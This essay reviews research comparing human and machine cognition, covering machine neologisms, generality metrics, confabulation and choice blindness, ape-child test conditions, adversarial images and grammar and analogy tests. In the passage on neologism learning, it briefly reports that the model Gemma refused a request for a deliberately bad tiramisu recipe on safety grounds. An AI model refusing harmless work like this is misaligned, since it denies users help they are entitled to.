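Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, go further and call for new words for machine concepts. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network, now known as the sentiment neuron, whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept *sentiment*ₘ, with the M for machine, because it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. They also argue that machine concepts can be worth learning. Other researchers, for example, extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

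*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes an experiment in which a familiar word affected a model in an unexpected way. The researchers added a new word to Gemma, a small Google model, and trained only the numbers that represent it, so that using the word in a request produced a single-sentence answer. When they asked the model for synonyms of the new word, it included "lack". According to *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), asking for "a lack answer" then made the replies much shorter, which an English speaker would not have guessed from the meaning of "lack".

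It is less clear that new words bring understanding. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to stand for whatever the language model Gemma rated as a good response. When they used the word to ask for extremely good responses, Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when they asked for extremely *not* good ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often the answers it rated lowest. The new word helped reveal this preference, but the team still needed an old word, "refusal", to describe it. They accept that ordinary language could describe any machine concept at length, but argue that a short word is easier to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat".

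Replacing human terms altogether would also have drawbacks. Strictly speaking, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, so the word is a poor fit for a chatbot's invented date. But "confabulation", which some researchers prefer, also describes something people do, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the alternatives bring their own metaphors. Boyle adds that new terms are hard to use consistently and can hide how categories are related. A geneticist and an ecologist who dropped "polar bear" would forget that they set out to explain the same animals. Ibrahim and Cheng don't want to abolish human terms either. A marked term like *sentiment*ₘ seems a fair compromise, because it keeps the connection with the human case while warning readers not to assume that the two are alike.

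### Whether generality is a human standard

Generality may itself be a human standard, even though it was supposed to replace human-likeness. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people define generality by what humans can do and then treat humans as the model of it. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. We call him good because he beats other people, but writing a program that beats him is no longer especially difficult. In their view, humans seem general to themselves only because they can't see what they are unable to do.

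Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine (an idealised computer) is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of each and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis and Musk are judging people by their competence under ideal conditions. That is legitimate, but anyone who does so has to judge language models the same way, and cannot fault a model for needing a longer run to find the answer.

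Generality can be measured without taking people as the reference. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, call a system fully general if it succeeds at every kind of task up to some level of difficulty. They separate this from capability, which reflects how much difficulty the system can handle. For example, two systems might each solve 62.5% of a set of problems. If one does consistently well on the easy problems and then much worse on harder ones, it is more general than the other, which has failures at every level of difficulty because it always fails at one kind of problem. On a test of completing letter series, one human participant was more general than a program but less capable. The measure doesn't always favour people, since on another test simple learning programs were more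 general than people of similar capability.

Whether difficulty can be measured independently of humans depends on how researchers rate it. They can rate a problem by its own features, such as how many items a solver has to keep in mind, or by how many solvers get it right. If the solvers are people, the rating still uses a human standard. Even the number of items may reflect a human weakness, since a computer can easily store thousands.

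Millière and Rathkopf can avoid most of this objection because they need only generality at a particular task. Which sums there are doesn't depend on which ones people do, so generality at addition isn't a human standard. False-belief stories are about people, and people decide which ones matter. That makes the subject human, but a system could still handle every such story by a method that no person uses. The objection is much stronger against calling a system generally intelligent, because someone then has to choose which tasks count, as Chollet argued.

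### How far a term can stretch

Millière and Rathkopf expect research on machines to move away from its human starting point, perhaps towards a new set of categories designed to explain machine intelligence. If the meaning of "theory of mind" changes with the research, the term could end up covering almost anything. On Boyle's account, however, the category must still include the human cases and improve predictions in its domain. Suppose someone credits a program with theory of mind because it has stored the right answers to 192 false-belief stories. They would wrongly expect it to cope with a 193rd, so the term would be too broad to help predict behaviour.

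Boyle also recommends a test from the philosopher David Chalmers: ban the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. If the two sides still expect different results from the next experiment, they disagree about the system. If they don't, they may only be using the word differently, or they may have different goals for the research. Boyle's limits can't settle a dispute about goals, because they apply only once researchers have chosen a domain. An optimist and a sceptic could each choose a domain that supports their own view of whether a broad category works well.

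Success can also mislead researchers about which competence a system has. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises claims about Centaur, a language model trained to reproduce people's responses in psychology experiments. Because its training rewarded agreement with people, a close match is unsurprising and doesn't show that the model works as people do. The paper calls the inference from similar responses to similar workings the ascription fallacy.

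Millière and Rathkopf don't commit this fallacy, since they infer competence from a model's use of a general method, not from its similarity to people. But the objection shows a difference between their criterion and Boyle's. A model's competence at addition depends on how general its method is, but whether its capacity is of the same kind as ours may also depend on shared mechanisms or a shared history, which generality alone can't establish. So someone who says that a model can add but doesn't do what we do is not a mechanistic chauvinist, and may well be right.

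### The choice of level

Millière and Rathkopf compare algorithms rather than hardware to avoid settling the question by definition before any experiment. But leaving out hardware also settles something in advance, because if a capacity did depend on its physical basis, comparing algorithms could never reveal that dependence. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes the related point, in a dispute about consciousness, that adding requirements about mechanism narrows the set of systems a theory treats as equivalent but still leaves out any remaining differences among them.

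Boyle is more flexible than Millière and Rathkopf. She thinks the right level of detail depends on what a researcher wants to explain. Someone studying memory loss after brain damage may need a category of memory that mentions the hippocampus, which would exclude every language model. A description of information processing is more useful for predicting what a model can do. On her view, the algorithmic level is a good choice for most questions about competence, but researchers have to justify it each time. A model may still fail to qualify at that level, since it may turn out to have only a lookup table.

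The algorithmic level has a technical problem as well. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) says that a network implements an algorithm if researchers can match its internal states to the algorithm's steps so that changing a state affects the output just as changing the corresponding step would. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any network passes this test for any algorithm if the matching can be as complicated as researchers like. In experiments, even untrained networks with random settings fit the algorithm almost perfectly, including on new examples, because the matching itself was doing the computation.

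Which algorithm a network counts as using therefore depends partly on how complicated a matching researchers allow. They often require a simple one, but this assumes that the network stores information in a simple way. The problem affects the experiment with Anna's cup less, because the researchers swapped part of the model's state directly. A claim that a model uses some general but unfamiliar method needs such direct evidence even more, because nobody knows beforehand what the method should look like, and a complicated enough matching could make one appear in any network.

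## How well people know their own reasoning

Researchers can look inside a network to find out how it reached an answer, but they have usually asked people how they reached theirs. Buckner thinks that scientists overrate human reasoning partly because they trust what people say about it. This can be right only if people know less about the causes of their decisions than they think. Psychologists have studied both how much people know about these causes and how much they think they know.

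### Causes that people overlook

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually all of them denied it.

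In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they answered eight questions, one of which asked them to name a detergent, with "Tide" as the expected answer. Across the eight questions, learning the relevant pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But these reports matched the real influence poorly. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who did was more than twice the researchers' estimate of how many had been influenced.

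Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even when he pressed them. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which Maier had found to be no help. All of these people credited the twirling weight and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

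Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an observer would, by judging what would be a plausible cause rather than by remembering the process. On this view, people are right when the real cause is obvious and wrong when it isn't. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers defends the related theory that we interpret ourselves as we interpret other people, but with some extra evidence, such as our inner speech and mental images.

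Nisbett and Wilson chose the situations in these experiments largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, so the results can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong in everyday life. A reanalysis of Nisbett and Nancy Bellows's related experiment found clear evidence that the participants had some access to what influenced them.

The stocking study is open to a more specific objection. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and keeps switching to the next pair unless it seems worse. She will tend to choose the last pair, but only because of the order in which she compared them. If she says she chose it because it seemed at least as good as the others, and that its position didn't matter to her, she has described her own thinking correctly. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that a habit of shopping around may explain the result. Ben Newell and David Shanks used this possibility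 to criticise the study in a 2014 review, where they concluded that the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions was much weaker than psychologists had assumed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that sceptics confuse a decision process with its causes, and that people introspect only on the process.

The objection is a good one, but it doesn't cover every case. Maier's participants had to say what gave them the idea of a pendulum, and they named the wrong event. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words, but that would better explain why participants gave no answer than why they confidently gave a wrong one.

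### Choice blindness

The early experiments mostly compared groups. If 20% of one group says "Tide" and 10% of another does, the word pairs had an effect, but nobody can tell which individuals they affected. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 cases, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

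Participants objected on the spot in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. People noticed somewhat more often when they could look for as long as they liked, but no more often when the two faces were less alike. The team calls the effect choice blindness.

Most participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Some of these explanations must have been false. For example, one man who had picked a blonde woman said he chose her for her dark hair. Others showed traces of the original choice, as when a woman said she had picked a solemn face for its smile. Independent raters found that explanations of real and switched choices did not differ in emotion, detail or certainty.

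The team notes that a radical reader might now distrust people's explanations of their real choices too. If true and false explanations sound alike, we can't tell them apart by listening, but that doesn't show that most of them are false.

Choice blindness also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) ran a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket with jars that had a lid at each end and a different jam or tea in each half. After a shopper had tried two samples and picked one, the experimenters secretly turned the jar over, so that she got the rejected sample when she tasted her choice again. By the most generous count, which included anyone who remarked that the sample was now stronger or sweeter, shoppers detected about a third of the switches. Even with cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they detected no more than half.

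### Noticing without saying so

These experiments rely on participants to speak up, and some may have noticed the switch but said nothing. According to The Psychologist, Johansson replied that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect was real. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports a more thorough check. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which later showed the wrong picture eight times, for five seconds each. Participants pointed out 56% of the switches as they happened. At the end, the researchers told participants about the switches and asked them to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet. Participants identified 83% of the switches they had not pointed out earlier, and wrongly picked about 3% of the other pairs.

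Many participants said they had stayed silent because they thought that they had pressed the wrong key, or that the switches were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened, a common sign of surprise, when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they said anything. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people report more switches when the experimenter seems unreliable, which also suggests that social considerations affect who speaks up.

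The case is weaker for the kind of picture that Johansson and colleagues used. In a second experiment with black-and-white photographs of faces, participants later identified only 29% of the switches they had not challenged. People remember unfamiliar faces poorly, so participants may have noticed more switches than they could later recall, but they may also have missed many. The researchers accept that their results may not fully apply to sleight-of-hand experiments, where a participant who objects has to doubt either their own memory or the person in front of them.

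If people notice the switch, they know more about their own choices than Buckner assumes when he uses this evidence. But their explanations are no more reliable for a listener. Ten participants in the first experiment never objected, and eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. This isn't confabulation, which has to be sincere, but a listener who took their reasons at face value would have been just as wrong.

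### Guided interviews

People may also know more about their choices than they report when simply asked why. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, repeated the card trick with 30 students and switched three faces for each. After two of these choices, they asked the usual question. After the other, they laid the card face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before showing it. The interviewer took the student back to the moment of choosing and asked what they looked at first, what happened next and how they knew they had decided, but never asked why. When students wandered into general explanations, she brought them back to that moment.

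Students detected 80% of the switches after such an interview, compared with 33% without one. Without the interview, they mostly explained their decisions by listing features of the face, such as a smile, whereas with it they described steps, such as keeping the first face in mind and laying it over the second like a tracing.

The interviewer knew which cards had been switched, so she might have hinted at it without meaning to. The team defends this by saying that the original experiments worked the same way and that recordings show no suggestions about the faces. A simpler explanation of the result is that a student who has spent half an hour picturing a face will remember it better, and so be more likely to notice that the card shows someone else. Nobody interviewed students for as long about the face alone, without asking how they chose.

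Even if the interview improved access to the decision, detecting the switch shows only that a student remembered which face she chose. Her account of why she chose it could still leave out a cause as unobtrusive as the position of the stockings. Petitmengin and colleagues accept that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but disagree with Nisbett and Wilson over whether people can become aware of it with help.

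### Split-brain patients and everyday explanations

Buckner also cites patients whose surgeons had cut the connections between the two halves of the brain, often to reduce seizures. Experimenters can show such a patient an instruction to get up and walk so that only the right hemisphere receives it, and the patient gets up. The left hemisphere, which handles most language, did not receive the instruction, but when asked why they got up, the patient readily gives a reason, such as wanting a Coke from the kitchen.

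This is a clear case of confabulation, and it shows that a person can produce a plausible reason without noticing that they lack the relevant information. But the patients are few, and surgery cut the route by which the information would normally have reached speech. Their mistakes can't show how often people with intact brains lack such information.

Malle, Knobe and Nelson found that people cite beliefs and desires more when explaining their own actions than when explaining other people's. This difference would be surprising if we explained ourselves exactly as observers do. Carruthers can account for it, since inner speech gives us extra evidence about what we believe and want. But people may also cite beliefs and desires because these make them look rational. The finding is about the kind of explanation people give, so it doesn't show whether their explanations are true.

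People can reason well and still explain their reasoning falsely. Maier's participants solved the problem, however they explained their solution. The evidence therefore supports Buckner's charge best against people who overrate human self-knowledge, and gives less reason to think that human reasoning itself is poor. It also counts against ranking explanations by how human-like they are, because the ranking assumes that we know how humans reason, and we often have only introspection to go on.

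### The illusion of understanding human decisions

People also overrate how well they understand other people's decisions. In five experiments with 2,699 participants, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021, *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*) found that people wrongly thought they understood how doctors make decisions, and so believed they understood doctors better than algorithms. The researchers conclude that people resist medical AI partly because algorithms seem hard to understand, and partly because doctors seem easier to understand than they are.

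Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, looked for the source of this illusion. They recruited 400 people online and told half of them that ordinary people are good at assessing the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and the other half that ordinary people are very bad at it. The participants then rated how well they understood the way a judge, or an algorithm, assesses this risk, explained the process step by step, and rated their understanding again. Trying to explain something often makes people realise how little they know about it, so a large drop suggests that the first rating was too high. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

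| What participants had read | Decision-maker | Before explaining | After explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people assess risk well | Judge | 4.64 | 3.26 |
| Ordinary people assess risk well | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.23 |
| Ordinary people assess risk badly | Judge | 3.76 | 3.29 |
| Ordinary people assess risk badly | Algorithm | 3.99 | 3.08 |

Participants who thought they could do the task themselves claimed to understand the judge better than they understood the algorithm, but this difference disappeared after they tried to explain the process. Participants who had read that people are bad at the task showed no such difference even before trying to explain it. Bonezzi and colleagues infer that we project our own way of deciding onto other people more than onto machines.

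Another experiment, about diagnosing arthritis from scans, supports this. Participants rated their understanding of a radiologist at 4.17 and of an algorithm at 3.23. Other participants first wrote down how they differed from the radiologist or the algorithm. Their rating for the radiologist was lower, at 3.25, while their rating for the algorithm was almost the same as the first group's.

The drop in ratings after explaining is indirect evidence of an illusion, because the researchers compared people's ratings of their own understanding before and after, and didn't check them against how judges or radiologists really decide. Writing an explanation could also make people too modest. But ratings of the judge fell more than ratings of the algorithm only among participants who had read that ordinary people assess risk well, and so believed they could do the judge's job, and it is hard to see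 why modesty would have that effect. Participants also seem to have overrated their understanding of the algorithm, since those ratings fell in both groups. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that just believing an explanation is available can make people feel they understand an algorithm, even if they never read it.

Bonezzi and colleagues also found that people demand more transparency from machines. Participants rated the need for a decision-maker to explain itself higher for algorithms than for people in criminal sentencing (5.79 against 5.17 out of 7), recruitment (5.66 against 4.73) and medical scans (5.77 against 5.43). The illusion of understanding may be one reason for this double standard, but there could be others. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, points out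 that a judge has come through a long and competitive career, which is some evidence of good judgement. A proven record could reassure people about an algorithm in the same way.

### Causes and justifications

Critics of neural networks often complain that nobody can see how the networks reach their decisions. Buckner says this complaint confuses two kinds of question. Some are about causes, such as why the network gave this output or how to correct an error, and others are about justification, such as why the output was right or when to trust the network. An explanation can answer one kind without answering the other. He argues that people confuse the two because they assume that a person who justifies a decision is also reporting what caused it.

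His example of a causal method is activity maximisation, which adjusts an image until it excites one unit in a network as strongly as possible. When Google researchers used it, the images showed creatures such as "pig-snails" and "camel-birds", which critics took as a sign of alien processing. But when other researchers applied the method to neurons in a living monkey, the images were just as strange. Such an image may help explain why a unit or a neuron responded, but nobody should expect it to justify a decision.

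Buckner describes a program that gives justifications for a network's moves in the video game *Frogger*. Its designers recorded what people said about their own moves while they played, then trained the program to attach similar remarks to similar moves by the network. The program's remarks were not directly connected to what caused the network's moves. Viewers still preferred them to the network's own confidence scores, which were probably closer to the causes. People thus seem to prefer explanations that sound like human reasons, whether or not they are accurate.

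Buckner concludes that human minds share any fundamental problem of opacity that networks have. This is a fair reply to a critic who thinks a network can't be intelligent because its workings are hidden, since the same argument would disqualify people. But it doesn't show that people and networks are equally opaque. Choice blindness, one of his main examples, now looks like weaker evidence than it did when he wrote, and the guided interviews suggest that people can sometimes recover more about their reasoning than they first report.

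In another respect, networks are easier to study than people. A researcher can rerun the same network with one word of the question changed, or replace part of its internal state, as in the experiment with Anna's cup. Nobody can do this with a judge. This access doesn't guarantee understanding, because a network's output may depend on millions of interacting numbers, but it lets researchers test an explanation directly.

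### Whether machines should have to explain more

Even if people and machines are about equally opaque, it may be reasonable to ask more of machines. Buckner allows for this and says he is concerned only with fair comparison. John Zerilli and colleagues argue against a double standard. They say people are often mistaken about their real motives and hide this by inventing reasons afterwards, so it would be unfair to require a full causal account from a machine. They think an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals, like those we accept from one another, should be enough if it predicts the machine's decisions as well as human explanations predict ours.

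Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply that some situations do call for more transparency from an algorithm than from a person, for instance in automated transport. If a driverless car hits a cyclist, knowing that the car "believed" the road was clear is not much use. Engineers need to know whether to repair a camera or retrain the network, and the same fault may affect every car that runs the software.

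Another reason for a double standard is that people can come to act on the reasons they give, even if something else caused their original decision. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she accepts a less experienced one the next day, so she has a reason to follow the rule she has stated. Later choice-blindness experiments suggest that giving reasons can have this effect. People who had explained why they chose a face they had actually rejected tended to pick that face when they chose again. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found that false feedback about people's political views could shift those views for at least a week, especially if they had given reasons.

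The *Frogger* program has no such effect, because it comments on the network's moves without changing the network. Language models are a less clear case, since whatever a model writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next. But this argument is about predicting future decisions, so it gives the rejected applicant no assurance that she has heard the real reason.

The dispute is mostly about what we should require of a machine before we rely on it, which depends on how much harm it could do and how easily we could correct it. A hospital could reasonably demand more explanation from a diagnostic program than from a radiologist without implying that the program's method is inferior. And if that demand turned out to be unfair, that wouldn't show whether the program understands medicine.

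### Lay belief and expert judgement

The experiments give good evidence that laypeople overestimate how well they understand human decisions. Other studies suggest that people also overestimate how much of their own minds they can access through introspection, though they don't think they can access everything. But Buckner's criticism is aimed at scientists, and the participants in these experiments were mainly shoppers, students and people recruited online. None of the experiments tested researchers who evaluate AI, who may know the literature on confabulation or be able to check their assumptions in ways that laypeople can't.

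A little evidence suggests that expertise offers less protection than one might hope. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they were no better than their participants at predicting what would influence people. Most of the things they expected to have an effect had none, and many that they expected to make no difference did. But they were predicting what affects a choice between stockings or words, which is a different task from judging how well people would do on a test written for a language model.

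Someone could test the charge directly by asking AI researchers to predict how ordinary adults will score on such a test, then giving it to a group of them. If the researchers consistently guessed too high, Buckner would be right about them. Overestimating people would still do little harm to a comparison in which people had taken the same test as the AI, because the researchers could use real scores instead of their guesses.

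## Tests that treat people and machines alike

Human scores are better evidence than a researcher's guess about how people would do, but only if the people and the machine took the test under the same conditions. The conditions often differ. People may have had instructions, practice and feedback that the model never got, or seen a puzzle as a picture when the model received it as rows of numbers. Psychologists who compare apes with children have argued about this problem for decades.

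### Apes behind barriers, children on laps

In *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)*, the primatologist Christophe Boesch (2007) listed five ways in which these experiments usually differ for children and apes. The children live with their families, while the apes live in captivity. Only the children are tested by a member of their own species. A barrier separates the apes from the experimenter. Young children often have a parent beside them, while young apes are away from their mothers. The tasks and materials are human ones.

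Boesch then reviewed 23 comparisons that had appeared over ten years, and counted how many concluded that humans were superior.

| Conditions of the test | Studies that judged humans superior |
|---|---|
| Barrier for the apes only | 13 of 16 |
| No barrier | 1 of 7 |
| Parent with the child | 11 of 12 |
| No parent | 3 of 11 |
| Both a barrier and a parent | 10 of 10 |
| Neither | 0 of 5 |

A parent who holds a child can give cues without meaning to, as the owner of the horse Clever Hans did. But the table doesn't prove that barriers and parents produced the results. Researchers may use barriers and parents mostly in certain kinds of experiment, such as gesture tests, and children may really be better at these tests. Boesch knew of no one who had run the control trials that would settle this.

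Tomasello and Call (2008), in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, rejected most of Boesch's criticisms. They said that experimenters already control for most of the differences he raised, and that captive apes seem to have no fewer skills than wild ones and if anything more, especially when people have raised them. But this last point also supports Boesch. If growing up among people improves an ape's score, then the test partly measures upbringing, and the children's upbringing prepared them better for it.

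*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) examined nine studies that had reported a human advantage. All nine recruited apes and children differently, tested them in different surroundings with different procedures, and compared apes who had little experience of human gestures with children who had a lot. In eight, the apes' and children's ages didn't overlap. One study compared one-year-old children with apes whose average age was 19.

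One of the nine studies tested whether apes and infants would point at something out of reach from where they were, or first move as close to it as they could. About half the infants pointed from where they were, and none of the ten apes did. The researchers concluded that only humans grasp what they and their partner both know. But the apes' food was six metres away, while the infants' toys were less than two metres away. When Leavens and his colleagues tested 166 chimpanzees with food about as far away as the infants' toys had been, about half of the chimpanzees signalled from where they were.

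In another of the studies, children did better than apes at using a pointing finger to find a hidden object. Chantek and Erika, two apes that had grown up in human surroundings, did about as well as the children. Two apes is a very small sample, but the result is what we would expect if experience with pointing matters.

Esther Herrmann and her colleagues, whose work is also among the nine, gave a large set of tasks to two-year-olds, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children and apes did about equally well on tasks about space, quantities and causes, but the children got about 74% of the social tasks right and the apes only about a third. Cages and unfamiliar experimenters can't have lowered the apes' scores on everything, but they may have lowered them on the social tasks, which depend on following a person's gestures. Leavens and his colleagues don't deny that a real difference may exist,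 but they say that no study of simple gestures has yet shown one, because none has separated the effects of evolution from those of upbringing and procedure.

Boesch also objected to treating one group as typical of a species. Most children in these studies were white, middle-class Westerners, and children in some other societies pass the false-belief test much later. In *Mothers, environment, and ontogeny affect cognition* (2020), he made the same objection to a well-known book about how chimpanzees understand the physical world, which was based on seven captive animals that had grown up together. A single language model is not a fair sample of language models either.

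### How many examples a child sees

Buckner cites Boesch's list and argues that critics of neural networks make similar mistakes. One of their complaints is that networks need far more data than people do. ImageNet, which researchers have often used to train image-recognition networks, contains 14 million hand-labelled images, while an infant seems to learn what a new toy looks like from playing with it once.

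Buckner replies that playing with a toy once gives an infant many examples rather than one. Studies of motion pictures suggest that human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images a second. At 10 images a second, ten minutes of play gives the infant 6,000 views of the toy. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, and replaying each view just five times would add 30,000 more. Buckner's own estimate is tens of thousands of examples.

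By the same count, an infant who is awake for 12 hours a day would get 14 million views in a little over a month. This makes ImageNet look much less excessive, but the comparison depends heavily on the unit. Six thousand views of one toy contain far less variety than pictures of 6,000 different toys, and hardly any of the infant's views come with a label. Near-identical views still help, because networks learn more from successive frames of video than from single pictures. But nobody knows how many of them equal one new picture, and Buckner admits that a proper way of counting is hard to devise.

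His reply is stronger on learning from a single example. People can recognise or draw an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing it once. Networks can do similar things, but critics object that they need extensive training beforehand. People have also spent years reading and writing other characters before they enter the laboratory, so if earlier practice counts against networks, it should count against people too.

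The complaint that machines need far more training than people is stronger for Go. AlphaGo learned from more than 160,000 recorded games and then played over 100 million against versions of itself. Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life, so AlphaGo played at least 2,000 times as many. Lee also studied other people's games and thought through moves he never made, but he would have had to replay each of his games 2,000 times in his head to make up the difference.

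Buckner leaves language out of his argument, and counting views would not help much with it. A more direct test for language is to train a model on about as much of it as a child gets. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reviews evidence that models can learn a good deal of grammar this way, including how phrases fit inside other phrases. So at least some of what large models learn from enormous amounts of text can be learned from far less. These results provide little evidence about whether the rest of their knowledge requires so much text, but children don't have that knowledge either.

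### Images that fool networks

Critics also cite adversarial images. In one well-known case, a network identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change too small for people to notice, it identified the same photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Rotating or smoothing such an image often removes the effect. It is harder to defend against a second kind of image, which looks like a meaningless pattern to people but which networks confidently label as a familiar object.

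People and networks usually face different tasks when shown a meaningless pattern, because the network has to pick a label from a fixed list, while a person can say that the pattern doesn't look like anything. In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone had people choose from a list too, asking them to guess which label a machine had given each image. According to Buckner, the participants guessed the labels of the meaningless patterns with high accuracy.

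Buckner compares this to an inkblot that looks like a duck, though nobody thinks it is a picture of one. The network may correctly identify the object a pattern most resembles but have no way to indicate that the resemblance is superficial. Even children find it difficult to distinguish what something looks like from what it is, and the network's designers never trained it to do so.

The result is weaker than it first appears, because people can guess a network's label without processing the image the way the network does. It also depends on which wrong labels people can choose from. If the network's label is "baseball" and the only alternative is "giraffe", people can pick the right one from a few curved red lines. Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers reanalysed the data in 2020 and ran five experiments of their own. They found that people agreed with networks much less than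 the original paper suggested, that agreement varied with the images and the experimental design, and that there was none for some kinds of adversarial image.

Later evidence on slightly altered photographs favours Buckner more. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The researchers had altered one copy to make a network classify it as a cat, and people chose that copy more often than chance would predict, even when the changes were very small. This suggests that people are sensitive to some of the same features as networks, but the changes only slightly shifted people's choices, whereas they can completely reverse a network's answer.

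Buckner also questions whether the network's answers are mistakes. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on adversarial images whose labels looked wrong to people, and the networks could then recognise ordinary photographs. The features that mislead a network must therefore carry real information about what ordinary photographs show. That makes the network's answers less foolish, but its perception is no more like ours, and a driverless car that misreads a stop sign is just as dangerous.

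### Nested sentences

A change in procedure completely reversed one gap, which concerned sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The dogs that the boy feeds are asleep". Here "feeds" has to agree with "boy", and "are" with "dogs". Buckner thinks humans are probably the only animals with this kind of recursive grammar.

In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested eight language models on sentences like this. The models almost always chose the right inner verb when it came straight after its noun. But when three words separated the two, as in "The dogs that the boy near the gates feeds are asleep", the models were right less than half the time. That is worse than guessing, so something in the sentence must have been misleading them. People also made mistakes on such sentences, but fewer than the models did. Lakretz and his colleagues concluded that the models' grasp of grammar was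 brittle compared with ours.

Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the beginning of each sentence, with nothing to indicate that this was a test of grammar. He gave models a prompt with a few completed examples, which was still less preparation than the people had. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had been tested on. Lampinen also reexamined the human results and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they started.

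The examples may have taught the models something, but a handful of sentences can't teach English grammar to a system that doesn't already know it. People had more opportunity to learn during the experiment than the models did, so anyone who discounts the models' improvement because of the examples has to discount the effects of people's training too. The original gap is therefore poor evidence that people handle nested sentences better.

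Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showed that how researchers question a model can affect its performance even when the test sentences stay the same. Models often did better when the researchers checked which of two sentences a model gave the higher probability than when they asked it which was better English, so having to answer the question was an auxiliary factor.

Checking a model's probabilities has no exact human equivalent, because nobody can read off the probability that a person's brain assigns to a sentence. Researchers who use this method for models but question people directly are again testing people and models differently, this time to the models' advantage. They may still be right to do so if they want to know what a model has learned, but to compare it with people, they should at least report its answers to the direct question too.

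### Analogies in a strange alphabet

A dispute over analogies shows that identical problems may not test analogy equally well in people and machines. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy. In one kind, *abc* changes to *abd*, and the solver has to make the same change to *pqrs*. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave people and GPT models problems that used a reordered alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. People did about as well as they had with the normal alphabet, but the models did substantially worse.

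Webb and his colleagues replied that the new problems require counting. To find the letter two places after *q* in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to find *q* and count two places forward. Language models of the time counted badly unless they could run a program. People also have to keep track of position, but they can glance back at the alphabet on the page. Webb's team reported that a version of GPT-4 with the ability to write and run code could solve such problems.

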